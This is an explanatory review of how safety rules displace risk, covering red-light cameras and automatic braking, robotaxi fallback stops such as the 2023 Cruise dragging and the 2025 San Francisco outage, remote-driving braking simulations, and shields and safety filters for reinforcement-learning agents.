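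### Red-light cameras and the driver behind

Studies of red-light cameras provide the clearest measurements of how a rule can shift risk to the car behind. The camera checks only whether a car enters a junction on red. Some drivers who would have driven through now brake, and the driver behind may not expect it.

*Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras* (Hu and Cicchino, 2025) combines the results of 35 earlier studies. It associates the cameras with 21% more rear-end crashes and 10% more rear-end crashes with injuries, but 7% fewer crashes of all types and 19% fewer injury crashes of all types. Since rear-end crashes rose, the other types as a group, including side-on collisions with drivers who run a red light, must have fallen by more than 7%, and those with injuries by more than 19%.

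This is risk displacement measured on real roads, and it is partly risk transfer, because the cameras protect people crossing on green while the extra rear-end crashes hurt people who stopped and people who ran into them. Injury crashes fell by nearly a fifth overall, so removing the cameras would probably do more harm than good.

A better remedy is to help the car behind stop in time. Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent crash. Hu and Cicchino used crash data from 19 states to estimate its effect on rear-end crashes at junctions with traffic lights. They then calculated the effect of the cameras if every car had automatic braking. The increase in rear-end crashes would shrink from 21% to 13.5%, and the increase in those with injuries from 10% to 5.9%. More than half of the increase in rear-end crashes would therefore remain. Injury crashes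 overall would fall by slightly more than before, 20.2%. All of these figures are projections from two separate estimates.

Automatic braking protects the car ahead, but it may also shift risk to the car behind. Park, Yoon and colleagues, in *Safety-Metric Based Emergency Braking System Considering Both Lead and Following Vehicles*, cite a finding that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking had about 20% higher rear-end collision rates than cars with only a warning or low-speed braking. They think this is because the cars behind could not always stop in time.

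Park and colleagues point out that the RSS distance likewise does not account for the room a following car needs to stop. They propose a system that calculates safe distances to the cars ahead and behind, and delays emergency braking as long as both distances remain safe. The distance to the car ahead always takes priority. In their simulations, the system reduced the number and energy of collisions. But they assumed that the following car responds in 0.2 seconds, far faster than a human driver, and that roadside equipment reports the positions of nearby cars.

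### Rear-end crashes involving automated cars

Human drivers may have trouble behind automated cars. In *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2020), Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues had 48 people in a driving simulator follow another car to a series of stop signs. The participants' braking differed significantly from that of a simulated automated car, which slowed at a constant rate, but not from that of a car that braked like a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite three studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Mismatched braking and closer following could each lead to more crashes, but these findings are not measures of crashes.

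Reports of individual crashes seem to confirm the worry. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where a human driver would normally have stopped too. A couple may have followed needless braking, including one in which the Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

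But a large share of crashes doesn't imply a high rate. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared crashes per mile for driverless Waymo cars and human drivers. They used about 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. To make the crashes comparable, they read Waymo's reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

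In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit a Waymo from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. That rate is 40% lower, but it is based on only 13 crashes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

Waymo has published figures for 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear crashes with injuries over the same distance. Waymo's cars had 88, or 48% fewer. For collisions between vehicles at junctions, the reduction was 96%. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark.

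Waymo's figure combines crashes in which its car hit another vehicle with crashes in which another vehicle hit its car. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that is hit, so human-driven cars would have been hit in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or roughly 85. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes involving American automated cars from 2021 to 2024, automated cars were hit about eight times for each time they hit another vehicle. At that ratio, other drivers hit the Waymo in about 78 of its 88 crashes. By this rough estimate, other drivers cause injuries by rear-ending Waymos nearly as often as by rear-ending human-driven cars, and most of the 48% reduction comes from Waymos hitting fewer vehicles.

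Koopman imagined a robotaxi that human drivers keep rear-ending because it brakes harder than they expect. Nothing in these figures suggests that Waymo's cars fit that description overall. Jang also looked for signs of abrupt braking and found that automated cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is a weak test because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

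All of these crash studies compare automated cars with human drivers. An automated car might avoid many rear-end crashes by braking smoothly but cause a few by braking to restore its gap, and its overall rear-end crash rate would not reveal the ones it caused. To count those crashes, researchers would have to compare the same driving software with and without the gap rule.

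## Stopping as the default response in driverless cars

Driverless cars brake to restore a gap, but they also stop when a component fails, after a collision, or when the software can't determine what to do next. No driver is there to take over, so engineers have to choose a fallback action in advance, usually some kind of stop.

### The minimal risk condition

The car should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering association SAE International defines the vocabulary of automated driving. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite its name, the condition is only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and some other action might carry less risk.

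According to Fortune (2025), developers generally program driverless cars to stop when the software can't determine what to do. A stationary car can't run into anything, and stopping gives remote staff time to look at the scene through the car's cameras. But a car stopped in a traffic lane is an obstacle, so developers often program it to pull over first.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, ranked faults on a five-point scale. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, describes the scale in an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. With the mildest faults, the car kept working until the end of the day. At the second level, it finished its trip and went in for repair. At the third, it pulled over, and at the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. At the fifth, when the main driving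 system had failed completely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

A driverless car can stop in its lane with little more than working brakes, but to pull over safely it must also correctly detect what is around it. In October 2023, a Cruise car pulled over after badly misjudging its surroundings.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

An empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. Exponent reconstructed what followed, measuring time from the moment the Cruise car hit a pedestrian.

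| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | A pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal. She passes through the Cruise car's lane and pauses in the Nissan's. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car, travelling at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer away. |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
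| 1.78 s | The Cruise car stops. |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her underneath. |
| 5.8 s | The software registers that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders a stop. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) further on, after reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h). |

The pull-over rule did not contribute to the first impact. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since the car could have avoided her only by braking at the instant she landed. Koopman is more critical, noting that the car had tracked both her and the Nissan and that their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that one might hit the other.

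The car dragged the pedestrian because Cruise's software misjudged where it had hit her. After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling over, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the tracking data placed her beside the car and the software recorded a side impact. It therefore ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact.

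The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this order should not have moved it. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software treated the car's position as unacceptable. The software had also stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person, but Exponent found that this made no difference to the response. After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

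These were errors of perception and mapping, but the fallback rule was also flawed. It let a car that had just hit a presumed person drive off a twentieth of a second after stopping, without establishing where that person was. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff. Staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then. A rule to stay put after hitting a person would have prevented the dragging even with the same errors.

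The dragging was induced risk, since a car without the pull-over rule would have stayed where it first stopped. A second fallback rule, triggered by the wheel readings, then limited the harm by stopping the car. Koopman notes that without this stop, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, partly on the ground that the company had not told officials about the pull-over. In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) attributes the defect to the collision detection software and states that the car would have stayed still with the update. It mentions no new requirement for a person to approve movement after a collision. The federal regulator, NHTSA, accepted the recall and closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise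 had stopped operating by then.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes also send remote staff a request to confirm that they have made the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for a response.

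On the day of San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They also made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to company data that city officials cited in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five signals crossed, although some of the stops may have happened away from those signals. The figure counts stops, and one car may have stopped several times, though some accounts report it as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

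KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That may be enough when cars need help at different times and for different reasons. In the outage, the cars all met the same problem at once and had to queue for an operator. A test with one car at one dark junction would have shown only a short, harmless pause.

At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to a summary of a March 2026 city hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, including at least two that first responders moved. Firefighters can phone Waymo to have a car moved, but they can't always get through, and the remote operators can't always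 move it. KQED reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself, which is plausible because human drivers would also have struggled without traffic lights. The company wouldn't tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders can't estimate how much those cars added to the congestion. The blocked ambulance and fire crews are stronger evidence of induced risk. If the cars blocking them had stopped to wait for confirmation, this was also risk transfer, because the check protects people at the junction while the delay endangers a patient or someone in a burning building.

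During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since begun sending every car information about regional outages so that it can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

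The software change makes cars wait less often, but it also removes some of the protection the checks provided. Waymo hasn't said how often a remote operator had overruled a car that was about to cross. If that almost never happened, the change removes very little protection.

### Blocked emergency vehicles

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, had already cited a mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023, after the mobile phone network was overloaded during a concert elsewhere in the city. They asked what would happen if a disaster cut communications or power to the traffic lights. By August 2023, the city's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitively led to an injury, but they delayed and distracted crews.

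The day before the hearing on the outage, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. At the end of the same month, at least 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The authorities reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions passengers stranded for hours and videos of some cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Wuhan is weaker evidence about stopping rules than San Francisco, because a system failure doesn't show that the cars were carrying out a planned fallback, but it does show the effects a fleet-wide stop can have, whatever the cause. China then suspended new licences for driverless vehicles,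 as S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports.

Texas decided to require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July, the US regulator NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026).

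A California law passed in 2024 required companies, from July 2026, to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The state will also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The ambulance delay in San Francisco was longer than that, but a much shorter delay can also matter to a patient.

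### Braking when the connection drops

A stop can also endanger the people directly behind. In remote driving, a person in a control room steers a car over a radio link. If the link fails, many current designs make the car brake immediately to a standstill. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated how this would affect a car behind.

The simulations started from drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. A filter picked out pairs of vehicles in which one was clearly following the other, and each video frame of such a pair served as a starting point, about 186,000 in all. In each simulation, the car in front lost its connection and braked at 3.4 m/s², a rate chosen as a compromise between ordinary and emergency braking. The driver behind reacted after a fixed time and braked at up to the same rate. A second set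 of simulations had the front car brake half as hard.

They used two models of the following driver. In one, the driver brakes at a constant 3.4 m/s² after the reaction time. In the other, a standard model from traffic research, the driver adjusts braking to the gap and speed. The ranges below cover both models.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
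|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Which row applies depends on how quickly the driver behind reacts. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash cites research in which most drivers responded within 1.5 seconds to an easily identified hazard straight ahead. Brettin and colleagues cite 2 seconds as enough for the "overwhelming majority", so the bottom rows probably describe slow or distracted drivers. However, a driver who sees a red light or a child near the road may expect the car ahead to brake, while a lost radio connection gives the driver behind no warning.

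The high rates are plausible because people routinely follow too closely to cope with a sudden stop. For a 2-second reaction time, the simpler model gives a rate of 49%, close to the share of gaps that Althoff and Lösch found too short on Lankershim Boulevard. Drivers who follow this closely usually avoid a crash because the car ahead rarely stops suddenly.

These figures apply only when a connection fails while another car is following. They don't give crashes per mile, which also depends on how often connections drop, and the study doesn't establish that. Many of the starting points are successive frames of the same pair of vehicles, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. All the starting points come from one stretch of road. The model leaves out steering, slopes and road grip, and it assumes the car behind has no automatic emergency braking.

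The simulation counts any contact as a collision and doesn't estimate injuries. Brettin and colleagues use an industry guideline to argue that front and rear impacts above roughly 4 to 10 km/h can injure people, and note that the speed difference could reach 50 km/h on such a street. A lorry behind would increase the danger. Even if the remotely driven car were empty, the impact could hurt the lorry driver or push the car into pedestrians. This is a reasonable argument that some of the collisions would be serious, but it doesn't show how many.

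Gentler braking would greatly reduce collisions from behind, but it would shift risk to the front. From 50 km/h, a car needs 28 m to stop at 3.4 m/s² and 57 m at half that rate. Over that extra distance, nobody is watching the road and the car may drift out of its lane. The study simulates only what happens behind the car, so it can't show which rate is safer overall.

Ordinary driver-assistance systems can't take over, because they need a human supervisor. One proposal is a "free corridor", in which the operator always keeps the car's stopping path clear. That would allow gentler braking, but the car would still have to steer itself along the path, and someone could step into it.

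### A wider definition of safety

A blocked ambulance may not count as a safety problem under the car industry's usual definitions. ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of physical injury to people. The standard covers only injuries caused by malfunctions. A robotaxi that stops as its designers intended has not malfunctioned, and it may not have touched anyone. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards from incomplete specifications and technical limits, but it still concentrates on crashes.

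Koopman and Widen propose to replace harm with "loss", meaning any adverse outcome, including damage to property, the environment or society. A loss counts as one regardless of who is to blame. Risk would combine the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with how much it matters to the people affected. A system would be acceptably safe only if it met a full set of "safety constraints", with evidence that it did. One constraint might limit total risk, and others might limit the risk to particular groups.

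This makes risk transfer a safety problem in its own right. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves all road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. It would pass a standard based only on total deaths but fail one that also limited pedestrian deaths. They also note that 11 of the fire department's 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which weakens the figure as evidence of unfair treatment.

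They think it is impractical for a car's designers to analyse every effect the car has on the city around it, so they suggest simple constraints on its behaviour. For example, a robotaxi might have to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the robotaxi's software has detected no risk of a collision. It might also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck.

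These constraints are themselves local safety rules. A car that must clear the lane for a fire engine might have to move when it has lost track of a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce a system's total benefit, or even its net safety. Their definitions would require designers to count a blocked ambulance as a loss, but do not specify how many prevented crashes would justify one. That would depend on which constraints regulators and the public chose.

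### The case for stopping

The main argument for stopping is that a car that cannot interpret its surroundings might otherwise drive into someone. Brettin and colleagues criticise hard braking but still consider it unacceptable for a car to continue with nobody in control. Koopman and Widen list robotaxis that kept driving when they should not have, including some that dragged fallen power lines and barrier tape down the street and one that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. But a stopping rule helps only if the car detects the problem, and Koopman and Widen consider detection harder than stopping.

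The harm that stopping prevents is hard to measure because blocked ambulances get reported and avoided crashes don't. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the city. That figure reflects everything the cars do, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of stopping.

Whether the nearly 1,600 long stops during the outage were worthwhile depends on what share of them prevented a crash with injuries, which is unknown. If one in a thousand did, stopping prevented one or two such crashes, which might justify three obstructed emergency responses and a lot of extra congestion. If only one in 100,000 did, the stops prevented almost nothing. Waymo's decision to let its cars cross more decisively suggests that it thinks many of the checks were unnecessary.

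Companies could better estimate whether stopping is safer by replaying each recorded stop in simulation with the car driving on instead, much as evaluators of the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS replay encounters without it. But even a result that strongly favoured stopping wouldn't justify long stops. A car that waits ten seconds at a dark junction and one that waits forty minutes both avoid crossing when they are unsure it is safe, but the second is far more likely to block an ambulance. More remote staff and a reliably answered hotline would shorten the wait without making any car drive on while unsure.

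## Shields that block a learning agent's unsafe actions

Engineers write a driverless car's stopping rules by hand, but they can also have a computer derive rules. They describe the environment and the outcomes to avoid, and an algorithm calculates which actions could lead to those outcomes. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces those actions while the agent runs.

Researchers mainly study shields for reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad, which is a serious problem if it controls a real machine.

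### How a local check can make a whole run safe

Most of this research models the environment as a Markov decision process. The model specifies the states the system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. For a robot on a slippery floor, the state could be the square it stands on, and the action "go north" might move it north 90% of the time and sideways otherwise. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

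*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced what is now the classical shield. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to learn how to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

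The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the water level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. A rule that closed the valve at 99 litres could act too late, because a valve that had just opened would have to stay open. When the water gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres.

The algorithm derives these limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. A state is "winning" if the agent can avoid disaster forever, even if the environment always does the worst thing the model allows. The shield permits an action only if every state that could follow is also winning. An agent that starts in a winning state therefore stays in winning states and always has at least one permitted action. Risk doesn't build up over time, because each permitted step adds none.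 The single-lane proof for RSS similarly links episodes of braking that are each free of collisions.

The classical shield also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, according to the model, the agent might then be unable to avoid a violation. In a simulated driving task, the shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones across four test domains.

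### When the rule has to tolerate some risk

Zero risk is often unattainable, or requiring it restricts the agent far too much. On a slippery floor, almost any route past a pit carries a small chance of falling in, and the classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a fall. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested this shield in a small slippery corridor, where it allowed only 2% of the actions proposed by an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety.

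A shield could instead limit the risk of each action, but the risk would still add up over many actions. If the limit is a 1% chance of disaster and 100 independent actions each reach it, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The total risk is about 63%, although every action is within the limit. To keep the total at 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.01%. The same calculation applies to a software agent whose actions a person approves one at a time.

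*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building shields, trains an agent to walk past lava with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. If the agent took 100 independent steps, each with the maximum risk allowed under the 0.001 threshold, its total risk would be about 10%. A real agent would probably take much less risk, but the shield doesn't guarantee that.

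Another approach, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available. It calculates the chance of disaster if the agent takes the action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if that chance, multiplied by δ, is no higher than the safest action's. An action may therefore at most double the lowest achievable risk when δ is 0.5, and only the safest actions are allowed when δ is 1.

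The problem is that the comparison starts over in every state. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent makes two decisions and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. At each decision, it can take a safe action or one with a 10% chance of immediate disaster. Suppose the total risk must stay below 20%.

| Risky actions taken | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Two | 27.1% |

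A δ-shield with δ set to 0.5 allows both risky actions because each raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, less than double. With ten such decisions instead of two, the shield would still block nothing, and the total risk could reach 69%.

The δ-shield can also be too strict. If the lowest achievable risk is zero, any multiple of it is also zero, so the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, even where the most reckless possible agent would stay within the overall limit.

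The excess in this example is uncovered risk. The agent proposes both risky actions and would have taken them without the shield, which doesn't check their combined effect.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield that remembered earlier risks would do better in the two-decision example. But Heck and colleagues prove that once the limit is above zero, even a shield with a perfect memory can't always combine the classical shield's two strengths, which are keeping every agent's total risk within the limit and leaving alone every agent whose total risk was already within it.

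A small example is enough for the proof. A coin toss sends an agent down a left or a right branch. On each branch, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that always leads to disaster. The limit on total risk is 50%.

| Agent | On the left branch | On the right branch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Risky | Safe | 50% |
| Ben | Safe | Risky | 50% |
| Cy | Risky | Risky | 100% |

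Cy exceeds the limit, so the shield must block Cy's risky action on at least one branch. If it does so on the left, it also blocks Ann, whose total risk is within the limit. Ann behaves exactly as Cy does there, and the shield cannot detect that she would have acted safely on the right. If the shield blocks Cy on the right instead, it also blocks Ben, who is within the limit too.

Probability limits are difficult for a shield because they cover everything that could have happened, and the shield observes only the events that occurred. Adding a random event at the start extends the proof to any limit strictly between 0 and 100%.

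The theorem shows that no shield can have both properties in every environment, though a shield may have both in some. It also assumes that the shield receives only the history so far and the proposed choice. An engineer who could inspect an agent's complete policy could calculate its total risk, approve Ann and Ben, and reject Cy. But a learning agent's policy keeps changing, and shields are appealing largely because they work with any agent.

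### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties in full, Heck and colleagues propose several that weaken one of them.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk an agent has taken beyond the safest possible play. It assumes that the agent would have played as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. In the two-decision example, the lowest achievable risk is 10% and the limit is 20%, so the agent can add up to 10 percentage points. The first risky action adds 9. The second would add another 8.1, because the agent has only a 90% chance of getting that far. That would bring the total above 10, so the shield blocks the second action.

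With the coin toss, however, this shield fails completely. Cy's risky action uses exactly the 50-point budget on whichever branch the coin selects, so the shield allows it on both branches and disaster is certain. The shield guarantees that it will never interfere with a safe agent, but on safety it guarantees only that some safe agent could have made the same choices on the path observed so far.

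The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent would have done the most dangerous thing possible on every other path, so it blocks the risky action on both branches. It always keeps total risk within the limit, but it may interfere with an agent for as long as an unsafe agent could have made the same choices. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as the classical shield.

A saturated shield also keeps every agent within the limit, and it is as permissive as that guarantee allows. In the coin-toss example, it could allow the risky action only on the left, which doesn't restrict Ann but blocks Ben, or only on the right. It could also allow the action on both sides, with a probability of up to 30% on the left and up to 70% on the right. The overall probability of the risky action is at most 50% in each case, so the safety limit doesn't determine which version is best. If the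 two branches endangered different people, the designer would be deciding who bears the risk.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general method for calculating one directly. Instead, they work towards one by starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and going through a log of choices that agents have proposed. They add a choice if even the most dangerous agent the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order matters, because a useless choice that comes early can use up the allowance for a useful one. Another version updates the shield only between runs, so it blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it later. Updating in the middle of a run would break the guarantee.

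They tested the shields on the corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task, with three kinds of agent. The table gives some results for the agent that ignores safety. Each cell shows the chance of disaster, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The lowest achievable risk was zero in every task, so the original δ-shield blocked all risky choices. The δ-shield in the table is therefore a variant that limits the increase in risk to a fixed amount instead of a factor.

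| Task and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, 100% allowed | 1.0%, 79% allowed |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% allowed | 47.9%, 100% allowed | 5.0%, 85% allowed |
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% allowed | 0%, 2% allowed | 10.0%, 20% allowed |
| Larger drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% allowed | 13.9%, 92% allowed | 20.0%, 74% allowed |

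In the power-management task, the additive δ-shield blocked nothing and left the risk uncovered. The risk was 47.9% with or without the shield, whatever the limit. In the larger drone task, the same shield kept the risk well within the limit and allowed more actions than the shield built from logs. It can work well, but nobody can rely on it to enforce a particular limit. The optimistic shield had no advantage over it in these tests.

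The new shields are practical for models with up to about 87,000 states, the largest size tested. The slowest shield handled about 700 decisions a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. But a realistic model of a city street would need far more states.

### What an agent learns behind a shield

So far the agent's behaviour has been fixed. If it learns while a shield is correcting it, the shield also affects what it learns.

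Safety filters are close relatives of shields, used for continuous robot motion. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes two ways they can interfere with an agent's learning. When a filter replaces an agent's unsafe action, the agent may credit the good result to the action it proposed. The filter also keeps the agent away from near-collisions, so the agent never learns how to get out of one.

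Alshiekh and colleagues had already warned that penalising an agent for proposing unsafe actions might not remove all such proposals from its final policy. They concluded that the shield must stay on after training.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of removing a shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents played a two-player version of Snake, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. The shield looked a limited number of steps ahead and blocked moves with more than a 1% chance of a collision. If every move was riskier than that, it allowed the safest one. Some agents also received a penalty for each move the shield blocked, with the blocking threshold set at either 1% or 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

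| Training method | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

The shielded agents all did better than the unshielded one during training. Once the shield was off, they won 94 to 172 fewer games and violated the safety rule more often. A more cautious agent on a different map showed the same pattern. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties helped only partly, because penalizing moves that might lead to a crash later teaches the agent less directly than crashing does.

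This is induced risk, because the agent would have crashed less if it had trained without the shield. It is also displacement in time, from training to use, but the risk appears only if someone removes the shield. With the shield on, no agent crashed, and agents lost only when the opponent finished its apples first. Könighofer and colleagues seem to have trained only one agent by each method, so part of the difference may be chance.

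*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents become dependent on a safety monitor by training 880 agents, with ten random starting points for each setting. It found that they sometimes do. In a two-dimensional spacecraft-docking task, one group succeeded in 92% of attempts with the monitor and 34% without it. In a three-dimensional version, agents that had received a small penalty whenever the monitor intervened succeeded 89% of the time with it and 92% without it. Agents that balanced a pendulum succeeded every time, with or without the monitor.

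Penalties made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it, and agents with the same settings could differ because of their random starting points. Across all the experiments, agents trained without a monitor but penalized for actual violations were consistently among the best when running on their own, which supports the Snake result. However, the fall from 92% to 34% doesn't measure the increase in crashes, because a docking can also fail when the spacecraft runs out of time.

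An experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) suggests the opposite. The agents had to cross grids with hazards they could only partly detect. Some trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then kept learning without it. The figures are average violations across six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
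|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents that lost their shield still did better than agents that had never had one. This result probably differs from the Snake result for two reasons. First, rewards were rare in these tasks (in one, an agent choosing actions at random reached the goal only about 1% of the time), so the shield helped agents survive long enough to find out what the task was. Second, these agents could learn from their mistakes after the shield was gone, while the Snake agents had finished learning. Phasing the shield out let agents make a few mistakes while the shield still prevented most of them.

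An agent's reliance on a shield does no harm if the shield is perfect and permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent that trains and runs behind the same filter can eventually perform as well as any safe agent. The proof requires a filter that prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats reliance as a goal, and its agents learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid triggering it.

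Removing a filter may still have practical benefits, such as saving computing time. Gadipudi and colleagues found that the joint safety calculation for a team of 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available for each decision. One standard learning method, trained with the filter, collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The method relied extremely heavily on the filter, but this result doesn't show whether it would have been safer if trained without one.

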